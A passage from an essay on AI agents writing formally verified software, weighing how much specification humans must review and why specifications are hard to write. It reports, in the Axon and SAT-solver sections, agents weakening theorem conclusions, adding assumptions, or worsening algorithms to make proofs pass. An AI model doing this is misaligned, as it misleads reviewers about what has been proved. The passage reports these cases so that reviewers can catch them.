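Even a short list of conditions can take judgement to review. The theorem about RSA-2048, a common encryption scheme, covers products of two different 1,024-bit primes *p* and *q*, but only if the greatest common divisor of *p* − 1 and *q* − 1 is below 2¹⁸¹. Randomly chosen primes practically always meet this condition, so the attack is still serious. A reader has to notice the condition and know enough number theory to see that it excludes almost no keys, because a condition that excluded most keys could be just as short.

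Someone who reread the framework for each of the nine theorems would read about 33,000 lines in total. Someone who read it only once would read the framework plus 2,200 lines of the algorithms' own definitions. Zhang and colleagues don't state the framework's length, but the table shows that the discrete logarithm alone uses about 4,550 lines of it. If all nine algorithms share only the basic machinery that the smallest of them needs, the framework is about 8,200 lines long. The total is then between 6,800 and 10,400 lines, or roughly a fifth to a third of the 33,000.

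### When sharing saves reading

Suppose *n* programs use the same shared base. Let *s* be the number of lines a reader needs from the base, and *a* the average number of lines that belong to each program alone. Then the reading comes to:

- *from scratch each time*: *n* · (*s* + *a*)
- *with the base read once*: *s* + *n* · *a*

The difference is (*n* − 1) · *s*. For a single program this is zero, so a team that builds a framework for one program saves no reading.

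Sharing also saves no reading if the programs use separate parts of the base, since somebody then has to read every part. It saves less if the base keeps changing, because readers have to recheck the changed definitions. It also saves less if companies don't trust each other's audits, since ten companies that each audit the base themselves will read it ten times in total.

A general base may also be longer than the definitions that a single program needs. Let *b* be the average number of lines a reader would face if each program had its own, narrower definitions. The base then pays off only if *s* + *n* · *a* is less than *n* · *b*, which means:

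*n* > *s* / (*b* − *a*), provided that *b* is larger than *a*.

Suppose a shared base has 3,000 lines and each program adds 50 lines of its own, while narrower definitions would take 500 lines per program. Sharing then saves 450 lines per program, which outweighs the base after 3,000/450, or about 6.7, programs, so it reduces the total reading from the seventh program on. If the narrower definitions took only 50 lines per program, sharing would never reduce the reading, though it might still be useful for other reasons, such as exposing mistakes through repeated use.

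### A compiler with its own definitions

The Axon compiler shows what happens without a shared base. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, Rinard (2026) describes how Claude Code built it from scratch in 34 days. It translates a simple language inspired by Fortran into instructions for ARM processors. The agent wrote the compiler, the proofs, and the definitions of what the language and the processor do. Four parts lie outside what the proofs can check:

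| Part | Lines (approximate) | Why somebody should read it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the source language | 200 | The theorems compare the compiled program with this definition |
| Model of the processor | 500 | It defines what the compiled instructions do |
| Parser | 650 | If it misreads a program, the compiler correctly translates the wrong one |
| Printer | 580 | It writes out the verified instructions and adds unverified code, for example for handling errors |

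Together they have about 1,930 lines, fewer than any of the nine quantum algorithms read from scratch, partly because the agent modelled only the instructions the compiler uses. Rinard considers modelling the whole ARM architecture an imposing task that would have brought this project little or no benefit. For a single compiler, a small model written for the purpose means less reading. But if another team's agent writes its own model for another compiler, somebody has to read that one too.

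A human also needs to read the statements of the correctness theorems and some of the definitions they use, which aren't included in the 1,930 lines, because Rinard's agent sometimes weakened a theorem's conclusion or added assumptions when a proof was difficult. The central theorem guarantees that any behaviour of the compiled program is also possible for the source program, but a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The human therefore also needs to read a separate theorem, which requires the compiler to produce a result for every well-formed program.

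Rinard scanned the four parts and found them plausible, but didn't audit them rigorously. He reports two problems that suggest what an audit might and might not find. The first involves a processor instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding only once, at the end. Axon's definitions round after each step, so a proved result can differ slightly from what the processor returns. A reader could find this by comparing the model with the processor's manual.

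The other problem is harder to find by reading. An early version of the compiler stored values in a register called x18, which macOS reserves. The model describes the hardware, which allows programs to use x18, so a reader could check every line of the model against the manual without finding a mistake. A test exposed the bug when a compiled program gave a different result from a reference version.

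Verification spared Rinard a lot of reading when the compiler changed. Axon's optimisations, about 1,350 lines, are unverified, but each one must produce a certificate that the optimised program still behaves correctly. A verified checker examines the certificate, and the compiler discards the optimisation if the check fails. The agent suggested a new way of assigning registers, then implemented and tested it in less than an hour, making some programs up to 1.85 times as fast. Rinard read none of this code, before or after the change. Comparing line counts at the end of a project misses this reduction in reading, which recurs with every change that doesn't alter the specification.

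### Leaving the proofs out of the percentage

Of the 38,188 lines of Lean in Axon, 30,997 belong to theorems and their proofs. The four parts a human needs to read make up about 5% of the total, or about 27% of the 7,191 lines outside the theorems and proofs.

The contrast is even greater in a smaller example. In *Show HN*, permute, a user of the forum Hacker News, presented a verified program that computes the overlap of two three-dimensional solids, which is useful in design software and games. The agent wrote more than 1,000 lines of program and more than 60,000 lines of proof, but a reviewer has to read only 93 lines of specification.

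| What somebody has to read | Lines | Share of all lines | Share without proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry program: specification | 93 | 0.15% | 8.5% |
| Axon: language and processor only | 700 | 1.8% | 9.7% |
| Axon: with parser and printer | 1,930 | 5.1% | 27% |

The last column is the fairer measure because it excludes proofs. Without verification, there would be no proofs, and a reviewer would have to read the program. If proofs are included in the total, longer proofs make the review burden look smaller. Zhang and colleagues count definitions and proofs together, so the proofs can't be excluded for the quantum algorithms, but doing so would certainly raise those algorithms' percentages.

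The 93 lines still need careful thought. They have to define which points belong to a solid, and permute chose to leave out the points on its surface. This works for overlaps, because two cubes that touch along one face then have no overlap, as most users would expect. But the same choice would be wrong for a program that joins solids. The two cubes should form one box, but the points on the shared face would belong to neither cube, so the box would have an infinitely thin gap inside. For joining, permute would therefore use a definition that includes the surface.

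The specification also covers only the geometry. permute once saw what looked like holes in a result and traced them to unverified code that converts exact fractions into the less precise numbers used by graphics hardware. The verified part uses exact fractions throughout, which makes it slow. A faster version could use the less precise numbers for some calculations, but a reviewer would then also have to read and trust assumptions about how the hardware calculates with them.

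### What less reading costs

Hickey's figure of over 90% less work for reviewers is an estimate. Counted in lines, the geometry program would just reach it, since 93 lines are about 91% fewer than 1,000. Axon would fall short, since its 1,930 lines are 73% fewer than the 7,191 lines without theorems. However, a reviewer who looked only at later changes to the optimisations would save far more.

Hickey has commissioned a first measurement, which will compare the length of the specifications with the combined length of the programs and proofs in 181 test conditions. He calls this ratio a proxy for attention. Because it includes the proofs, it may make the reduction in reading look large even where a specification is as long as its program.

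The extra cost of having agents write specifications and proofs is better documented. In *SaltBench*, Hickey (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build five small software components in Rust. Some agents only had to write the program, while others also had to specify and verify it using a reduced version of his Salt method. He ran each combination of component and task three times. The table compares the median costs and gives two values where the result depends on whether three runs from an earlier test are included.

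| Component | Cost with specification and proof, relative to the program alone |
|---|---|
| Crc32, a checksum | 1.16 |
| LRU, a cache | 1.15 or 1.28 |
| LZW, a compressor | 1.37 |
| Paxos, a protocol for agreement between computers | 2.24 or 2.43 |
| FreeList, a memory manager | 2.81 or 2.89 |

Verification cost more for every component, but how much more is uncertain. The FreeList runs without verification ranged from $13.01 to $23.38. Hickey calculates that, with three runs each, the experiment can reliably detect only a difference of about two times or more, and only Paxos and FreeList reached that. He therefore warns against treating the values as a general multiplier. The added cost can also be much higher with a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 5 cost at least 12.9 times as much on FreeList when it also had to specify and verify the component.

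Hickey also gave both groups a finished specification, to separate the cost of writing one from the cost of proving the program correct. Verification then cost more for three of the four components and slightly less for Crc32, but four components are too few to draw any conclusion.

Programs written with verification weren't noticeably better. On hidden tests, all 18 completed programs from the Opus 5 agents without verification passed, as did 11 of the 12 with it. The tests were probably too easy to show a difference, and a proof covers inputs that tests miss. But this experiment gives no reason to expect that paying more for verification will reduce test failures, so the reasons to pay more are the guarantee and the reading it saves.

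Verification added little to the cost in dollars. At list prices, the median LZW run cost $13.95 without verification and $19.18 with it, and for Paxos the difference was at most $21. An hour of an experienced programmer's time usually costs more than that, so verification would pay for itself if it saved a reviewer about an hour on such a component. But Hickey didn't measure how long anyone would have spent reading the programs.

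### Whether fewer lines take less time

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that people can supervise AI systems by checking the short part of an argument while a machine checks the long part. He says that checking whether a Lean statement matches an informal theorem takes dramatically less work than checking its proof. This is surely right for a theorem like Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state and hundreds of pages to prove. But like Kleppmann, he compares checking the statement with checking a proof, not a program.

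A line of logic can take much longer to read than a line of code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a formula for a resource limit costs a reader far more attention than a routine entry, though both count as one line. For phase estimation with *t* binary digits, the limit on gates that act on a single quantum bit is:

2*t* + 3 · *t*(*t* − 1)/2.

A reader has to know how the algorithm usually works to judge whether this is the right limit. It applies one gate to each of *t* quantum bits and then runs the inverse quantum Fourier transform, which uses another *t* single gates and one operation for each pair of quantum bits. Each of these operations takes three single gates. Since there are *t*(*t* − 1)/2 pairs, the formula is correct. For *t* = 10 it gives 155 gates. Confirming this may take a minute for somebody who knows the field and an afternoon for others.

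Reading the geometry program's 93 lines of specification instead of its roughly 1,000 lines of code saves time unless each line takes about 11 times as long to read. For Axon, the limit is about 8.5 times, counting only the 700 lines that define the language and the processor as specification, because the parser and printer are ordinary code. A newcomer to formal logic could exceed either limit. One commenter on permute's post expected to find thousands of lines of poor code easier to understand than the 93 lines. In reply, permute said that such notation had been hard for him too, before he took a university course with weekly exercises.

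Accuracy matters as well as time, because a person who reads 1,000 lines of code may still miss a bug, while the proof rules out every violation of the specification. But people also miss faults in specifications, as the reviewed references in CLEVER showed. Miranda concedes that shallow reading remains a danger. He and his colleagues have noticed that models produce text faster than anyone can read it, which tempts people to skim and trust it.

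An agent can explain its specification in plain language to spare the reader the formal text, but some of the explanation may be false. Hickey had some agents that were writing Lean for CLEVER problems also restate their main statement in words and explain why it holds. Models checked the 915 sentences these agents wrote and counted 39 (4.3%) as false, though Hickey estimates that up to ten of the 39 may have been counted wrongly. Even so, a reader who relied on a long explanation instead of the formal text would probably come across some false sentences, with nothing to mark them as false.

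He then tested whether a Gemini model could understand the Lean files, with and without those explanations. For some questions, it had to decide whether a given output was correct for a given input, and every answer that could be scored was right. For others, it had to identify which of eight definitions the main one depends on, directly or through other definitions, and it was right about 97% of the time with both kinds of file. The scores were too high to show whether the explanations helped, and they don't show how well people would do. They suggest that a model can list statement dependencies fairly reliably, though a tool like the one Zhang and colleagues used can do so exactly.

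Hickey plans to include people in a further experiment, which will compare Lean with an older style of logic that he hopes is easier to read. It will use five specifications, each written in both formal languages and in ordinary mathematical notation. The readers will be models from two companies and software engineers who know neither language. Someone who didn't write the specifications will prepare the questions, including some that the specification doesn't answer. One specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause to catch readers who answer from memory. A team could already run a similar test on its own reviewers by planting a wrong clause in a specification and recording whether they find it and how long they take.

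## Where specifications remain hard to write

Many kinds of software have no specification. Metz reports in The New York Times that start-ups such as &Truth and Axiom, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to verify the world's software with AI. To do that, somebody must first specify how each application should behave, but designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. The amount that better agents can help depends on why the specification is missing.

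### No agreed statement exists

Galois, a research company that verifies software for clients, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that most software has no complete formal specification and may never have one. It compares two imaginary projects. A verified version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, would be absurdly expensive, but people basically know how to build one because CompCert, a verified C compiler, already exists. For a verified web browser, nobody could even write down the theorem to prove. Galois sees reason to believe that no precise and coherent specification of such systems is possible.

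It lists five characteristics that the most useful formal specifications often share. The last column adds a case where each one is missing.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | Fairly simple mathematical notions are enough to write it | A tariff table with hundreds of unrelated rates |
| Easy to reason about | People or tools can use it to understand the system | A 7,000-page requirements document |
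| Encapsulated | A clear boundary separates the system from everything outside it | A browser whose pages depend on fonts, extensions and remote servers |
| Broadly agreed upon | Designers and users accept that the system should match it | PDF, which different programs interpret differently |
| Stable under change | Small changes to the system leave it mostly intact | A shop whose discount rules change every month |

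Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description, and they are the well-known successes of formal verification. Galois considers them a tiny and unrepresentative group, but concedes that they seem easy to specify only because researchers spent half a century developing the tools, so the group could still grow.

PDF has been hard to specify formally, even though it has a well-maintained standard, a huge stock of example documents and many programs that read them. Galois spent several years formalising it in a project for DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some documents in a large collection were clearly malicious and some clearly followed the standard, but the researchers couldn't classify most of them as good or bad. When a document doesn't open, people tend to blame the program that reads it, so every PDF reader repairs faulty documents, each in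 a slightly different way. The finished formal specification didn't match how real PDF readers behave or settle how they should behave.

Parsing is easier to specify for some formats than for PDF. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, a system in which agents turn the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions of data formats, and a tool generates verified parsers from them. This worked for 20 network formats, including DNS and QUIC. A network program can usually reject a malformed message, but a PDF reader that rejected every faulty document would lose its users. A company that controls the software that both writes and reads its PDFs could specify a strict subset of the format and refuse everything else. This would give it a clean specification but anger some customers.

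### Properties worth proving without a full specification

Nobody has to define PDF to state some things that a PDF reader must never do. For every file, valid or not:

- the reader never reads or writes outside its own memory;
- it finishes, or reports an error, within a fixed number of steps;
- it never sends the document's contents over the network.

Paulson (2025) argues in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* that verification is useful before it is complete. Even a sorting program has several requirements, which may include keeping records with equal keys in their original order and staying within limits on time and memory. Proving that the program meets one of them adds knowledge, whether or not the others are ever proved. He points out that large projects such as seL4 also advanced one milestone at a time, and that none can be called 100% complete.

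Panchekha similarly argues that parts of a program can be specified even when nobody can formalise its main purpose. Researchers at the University of Washington set out to verify the software of a neutron therapy machine. No one knows enough to prove that the machine cures cancer, but it is possible to prove that the beam turns on and off when it should. The designers had already turned the vague goal into more specific decisions, many of which can be written as logic.

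Even a very incomplete postcondition can catch a real fault. Sireum's *Using Contracts to Capture Important Properties Rather Than Full Behavior* gives the example of an absolute-value function whose contract requires only that the result not be negative. A function that always returns 0 would pass, but Java's standard function would fail because the absolute value of −2,147,483,648 doesn't fit in 32-bit arithmetic, so the function returns the same negative number.

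Small specifications are quicker to write. For a system that does A, B and C, Wayne recommends three specifications, one per part, each assuming that the other two parts work. A fourth, less detailed specification can show how the parts interact.

Galois agrees with much of this. It counts the guarantee that safe Rust programs have no memory errors as a simple formal specification, and it thinks the core of most systems follows some formal specification. The disagreement matters most in deciding whether people can stop reading the program. If the proofs cover only crashes, leaks and, as in Farchi's bank, the conservation of money, somebody still has to check the rest by reading or testing. For example, a PDF reader that showed a blank page for every document would satisfy all three properties above.

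### The specification is nearly as long as the program

Perkins (2015), in *Specifications, error checking & assert*, warns students that a complete specification is often at least as difficult to write as the code. *The Specification Spectrum* calls this "specification inversion" and expects it in chaotic real-world applications, where the specification may be longer and harder to write than the program, but it gives no measurements.

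Some specifications have to be long. An interpreter, for example, runs programs written in another language, so its specification has to define that language. An `if` and a loop need separate rules because no general principle yields both. In the Djinnlang tests, the specification for a small interpreter was almost as long as GPT-6 Astra's first version of the program.

The seL4 microkernel is a much larger example. When its first proof was completed in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C. Its abstract specification, which describes how the kernel behaves towards the programs that use it, had 4,900 lines of Isabelle, or 56% as many. The C code took up 15,000 lines when translated into Isabelle, so in the same notation the specification was about a third as long. A kernel offers programs many operations, and a description of how to create an object doesn't cover how to delete one.

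Writing this specification took about four person-months. The kernel itself took about 2.2 person-years, mostly spent on a Haskell prototype. This is rare evidence that even a long specification can be quicker to write than its program. However, the developers had already designed and programmed a first version of the kernel, so they knew much of what to specify.

The first stage of the proof connected the abstract specification with a more detailed one. It led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one. About half of the changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof more convenient.

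A team can make a long specification easier to use by proving short statements about it. The seL4 developers have a separate model that contains only the kernel's access rules, and a reader who wants to know whether one program can interfere with another can start there. Without something short to read, people may just trust the word "verified". Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* guesses that most people who use seL4 have never read its formal model in detail.

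Like the table of customs tariffs, a complete specification of tax rules has to list every rate, but the rates ought to fit together. Suppose people pay nothing on the first 10,000 they earn, 20% on the next 30,000 and 40% on anything above that. Earning more should then never leave anyone with less. With *T*(*x*) for the tax on income *x*:

for all *x* ≤ *y*: *x* − *T*(*x*) ≤ *y* − *T*(*y*).

A specification for an income tax program might require that earning more never leaves a person with less after tax. Suppose the tax is 20% on income between 10,000 and 40,000, and 40% on income above 40,000. Somebody who earns 40,000 pays 6,000 and keeps 34,000. A program that wrongly charged 40% on all the income of anyone earning over 40,000 would leave a person who earns 40,001 with only 24,000.60, so the property would expose the mistake. It wouldn't expose a rate of 25% in place of 20%. Some real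 tax and benefit rules also cause sudden drops of this kind, and in those cases the property contradicts the law. Worked examples from the tax office would be a better check on the individual rates, because the author of the specification didn't write them.

*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes an experiment in which Spiwack wrote the specifications for a small SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, and left nearly all the code and all the proofs to an agent. The solver's specification was simple, but the main invariant needed for the proof took about 50 lines, and he forgot parts of it. The agent then spent a long time trying to prove something that couldn't be proved. Spiwack believes he would have finished sooner by writing the program by hand, without a proof.

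Spiwack also says that the solver's parser and command line can't really be specified. That is too strong for the parser, which one could specify as the reverse of a printing function, as Henniger and colleagues did for numbers. The claim is more convincing for the command line, whose error messages and options are matters of taste.

### Nobody thought of the requirement

Lean-zip's round-trip theorem covers data that starts in memory and is recovered unchanged, but the unverified part of the library that reads ZIP archives has to handle files that a stranger may have written. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that four inputs crashed the library when a Claude agent tested it. The agent ran 16 test generators against six of the library's entry points for about 19 hours, and also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses of zlib.

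The archive reader crashed because it used the size in a file's header without first comparing it with the file's length, a check that the ordinary `unzip` program makes. An attacker could use this flaw for a denial-of-service attack, shutting down a service that unpacks other people's files.

The same missing comparison also let a ZIP file trigger the memory fault in Lean's runtime. So one short requirement on the archive reader would have closed both routes:

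*bytes requested* ≤ *length of the file*.

The runtime would still have been faulty, and other Lean programs could have triggered the fault. But lean-zip would not have passed the runtime an absurd size from a ZIP header.

A requirement that rules out a specific attack is easy to write once somebody has seen that attack. A more general one, such as "never runs out of memory", is harder. Lean's logic describes which result a function returns, not how much memory the compiled program uses. Somebody also has to decide how much memory to allow, because DEFLATE can legitimately expand data about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte archive may unpack to 10 gigabytes.

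The tester compares this case with a 2011 study of CompCert, in which random tests found faults in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. In both projects, a tool could have listed the places where the gaps were. A script could report every function that receives data from outside and isn't mentioned in any theorem. For lean-zip, it would have listed the whole archive module. The script wouldn't have supplied the missing requirement, but an agent could have proposed candidates from past faults in similar programs.

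A list of what the proofs leave out helps the people who rely on them. Galois published a page with 30 or 40 caveats for its proofs about AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's cryptographic library. Galois warns that such caveats tend to disappear as people pass the result on. The client's engineers simplify them, the technical director hears only the simplified result, and the press office may announce that the system has no bugs.

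### The world has to be modelled

A proof about a program that controls a machine, stores files or sends messages also relies on a description of the machine, the disk or the network. *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist* (Wayne, 2026) treats this environment separately from the system's specification and the properties the system should have. An agent can write such a description, but the proof-checking kernel cannot check whether it matches the real world.

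*Hardware.* The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the processor worked correctly. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, it covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and left out the boot code and the kernel's 600 lines of assembly code. People could verify those parts too, with more work, but Paulson argues that the processor is different because a more detailed model is always possible. A model of a chip as a digital circuit leaves out overheating and signals that arrive late, and a model that included those would still leave something out. In his view, the purpose of testing verified code is to test the model. Such testing revealed Axon's fault with a register that macOS reserves.

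*Operating systems.* Suppose a text editor saves a document by writing a new file and then renaming it to replace the old one. If the power fails, the user should have either the old version or the new one. A proof of this might assume that the disk stores the contents before the rename, but some real file systems have done it in the other order, which can leave an empty file. One remedy is a shared model that its developers have tested against the behaviour of real file systems. *QED at Large* (2020) describes such a model, a formal specification of POSIX file systems, the kind that Unix-like systems provide.

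*Rounding.* A program that adds a list of numbers seems to have an obvious postcondition, that the result equals the sum. With ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers, no program can satisfy it for every list. Adding 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ in that order gives 0 instead of 1, because the format has no number for 10¹⁶ + 1. If nothing overflows, a program that adds *n* numbers one after another can guarantee this instead:

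|*result* − *sum*| ≤ (*n* − 1) · 2⁻⁵³ · (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|).

For the three numbers above, the bound is about 4.4, so a result of 0 satisfies it. A library such as VSCL could provide the theory behind the formula, but somebody still has to decide whether an error of this size matters. If it does, they can require the floating-point number closest to the true sum, which needs a slower and more complicated program.

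Timing remains hard to specify. A sorting program can satisfy its postcondition and still take a week to run. Spiwack's agent sometimes worsened a function's algorithm to make a proof easier, and the specification allowed it. A limit on the number of steps rules out the worst algorithms, but a requirement such as "within 10 milliseconds" needs a model of how long each instruction takes on a particular processor. *QED at Large* mentions work that extended seL4 to ensure hard deadlines for system calls. For most programs, it is more practical to prove that the output is right and test the speed, as Paulson advises.

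Concurrent programs are hard to specify because operations that each meet their own specification can still produce a wrong result together. Suppose an account holds 100, and two parts of a bank's program each withdraw 60 at the same moment. Both read a balance of 100, subtract 60 and write back 40. The customer has received 120 and the account still shows 40, though each withdrawal, taken alone, satisfied its postcondition. The usual remedy is to require linearizability, which means that the operations must have the same results as if each had happened in a single instant. The second withdrawal would then have to read a balance of 40 and fail. Specifiers can reuse this definition and keep the short specification of a single withdrawal.

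*Distributed systems.* If a shop's server asks a bank to pay 50 and gets no answer, either the request or the reply may have been lost. If the server asks again, the bank may pay twice. A specification can require that the bank never pay more than once per order, and a program can meet this on any network if every order has its own number. But proving that the payment will eventually go through requires assuming that the network delivers some of the messages. In an example by Wayne, each message in the model can be handled well or badly, and a tool called a model checker checks the combinations.

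Some programs have no natural point at which a postcondition should hold. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for an event handler that runs whenever a user or another program does something. Researchers discussed possible answers in September 2025 at a week-long seminar on specifications at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, summarises a proposal by Reiner Hähnle for contracts that also describe what should happen before a procedure is called and after it ends. Amazon's Michael Whalen described specifications that span several cloud services as a grand challenge.

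Specifications are hard to write for components that interpret sensor data. If a car has to brake for pedestrians, the precondition might be "the camera image contains a pedestrian", and nobody can write that as a formula over pixels. Developers therefore train a neural network on examples. Ekaterina Komendantskaya told the seminar that engineers can often write a useful specification for the system that the network controls. For example, they may know the distance at which a collision becomes unavoidable, and can require the car never to get that close to an obstacle. She used this approach to verify a simple simulated car controlled by a neural network. Such a specification does not address whether the training images resemble real streets.

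### People disagree or change their minds

A shop takes 10% off orders of at least 100 and also accepts vouchers worth 10. A customer with a voucher orders goods for 105. If the discount is applied first, the customer pays 84.50. If the voucher is applied first, the total drops below 100, so the discount no longer applies and the customer pays 95. Both rules are precise, and an agent could prove a program correct for either. The shop has to choose between them, and its marketing and accounting departments may well disagree.

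Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which can mean keeping one copy of each number, giving [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs twice, giving [1, 3, 4]. He argues that only the user can determine which specification is right, so tools should ask the user about the cases that matter most. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they differ and asks the user to accept or reject a result. In the shop example, it would ask about an order for 105 and not one for 50, which costs 40 under both rules. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

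Asking the user what a specification should say works only if the user has an answer. When Galois asks clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about the situation. When Galois reports that a system violates its documentation, clients may reply that the violation doesn't matter, or that they changed the rule six months ago. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no system that turns ambiguous requirements into correct and complete safety specifications across open-ended tasks.

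For user interfaces, the most important goals may never become formal. Panchekha, who works on specifications for web page layouts, considers attractiveness and usability unformalisable as far as anyone now knows. But designers pursue those goals through choices that are easier to state, such as two columns and a footer with contact details on the right. A rule that no button may leave the screen is a short predicate. For every window width *w* of at least 320 pixels:

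0 ≤ *left edge*, and *left edge* + *button width* ≤ *w*.

Proving it requires a model of how browsers arrange a page, which again brings up the question of what a browser is.

The Dagstuhl seminar's general conclusions apply to user interfaces and business rules, though it reached no separate conclusion about either. The participants couldn't agree on what a specification is. Some meant a description of expected behaviour, while others included almost everything that developers produce, even code. They decided it was more useful to discuss a specification's properties, such as whether people can read, analyse and modify it. One group described validation as checking a formal model against the real world or against what the people concerned have in mind. The group also noted that the field has no shared definition of a good specification.

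Another group recommended that experts describe their field of work with the help of a language model, which can draft descriptions and suggest cases they have overlooked. It advised against encouraging non-experts to do the same, because they can't judge the output. In the shop, this means that somebody who knows the pricing rules should work with the agent, even if that person can't program.

Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed reported early results that support this caution. People and groups of agents had to design adaptable search-and-rescue drones under the same constraints. The agents wrote well-formed documents but often fixed details too early and let the meaning of terms drift. The seminar's report calls the results "specifictions" because they only looked like specifications. Checking a model properly also takes a lot of work. In Pamela Zave's formal model of computer networks,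 62% of the code exists only to validate the rest.

Changes of mind are a separate problem, and here agents have already helped. Spiwack found them good at carrying a small change through a program and repairing its proofs, which used to be among the largest costs of formal verification. What the new specification should be is still for people to decide. They can keep that decision small by separating what changes often from what shouldn't change. The shop could treat the discount, the threshold and the voucher's value as inputs, and require for all of them:

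0 ≤ *price* ≤ *total value of the goods*.

If the discount then rises from 10% to 15%, the theorem and its proof stay valid. If the shop applies vouchers first, it has to rewrite the rule for calculating the price, but not this limit.

An exploratory study by Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert, also presented at Dagstuhl, suggests a similar trade-off in how people write specifications. Participants who divided a specification into modules had fewer problems with requirements that no program could meet, and debugged faster. Those who added one requirement after another found the method more natural and could check their specifications more easily as they went.

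### Kinds of program compared

The third column of the table includes standards and laws written in prose, which somebody has to translate into logic before an agent can prove anything about them.

| Kind of program | Does a short predicate exist? | Does a reusable specification exist? | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and searching | Yes | Yes, in formal libraries | Whether the order of equal entries matters |
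| Cryptographic functions | For some; others are defined by their algorithm | Yes, in published standards | Whether the translation is faithful and the method secure |
| Compression | For the round trip, but not for "small and fast" | Yes, for the file format | Size, speed and limits for hostile files |
| Parsers for network formats | Sometimes; often the format description is the specification | Yes, in published standards | Whether the description matches the standard |
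| Document readers and browsers | Only for partial properties | Standards exist, but real programs deviate from them | What to do with faulty documents |
| Compilers and interpreters | The theorem is short, but the language definition is long | For some languages; for C there are many rivals | Which definition to use |
| Operating-system kernels | For properties such as isolation, but not for every operation | Partly, in models of processors | Which operations to offer and which hardware to trust |
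| Numerical software | Often, as a limit on the error | For the mathematics; libraries for rounding are young | How much error is acceptable |
| Concurrent and distributed systems | Often, for single properties | Yes, for general conditions such as linearizability | Which failures to expect |
| Tax and tariff calculations | Only for plausibility checks | The law, in prose | What the law means, and every rate |
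| User interfaces | For rules about layout | Rarely | Whether people can use the result and like it |
| Business software | For a few lasting rules, such as limits on a price | Rarely | What the business wants, and who decides |
| Systems with trained components | For the surrounding system, such as a safe distance | Rarely | Whether the training examples match real conditions |
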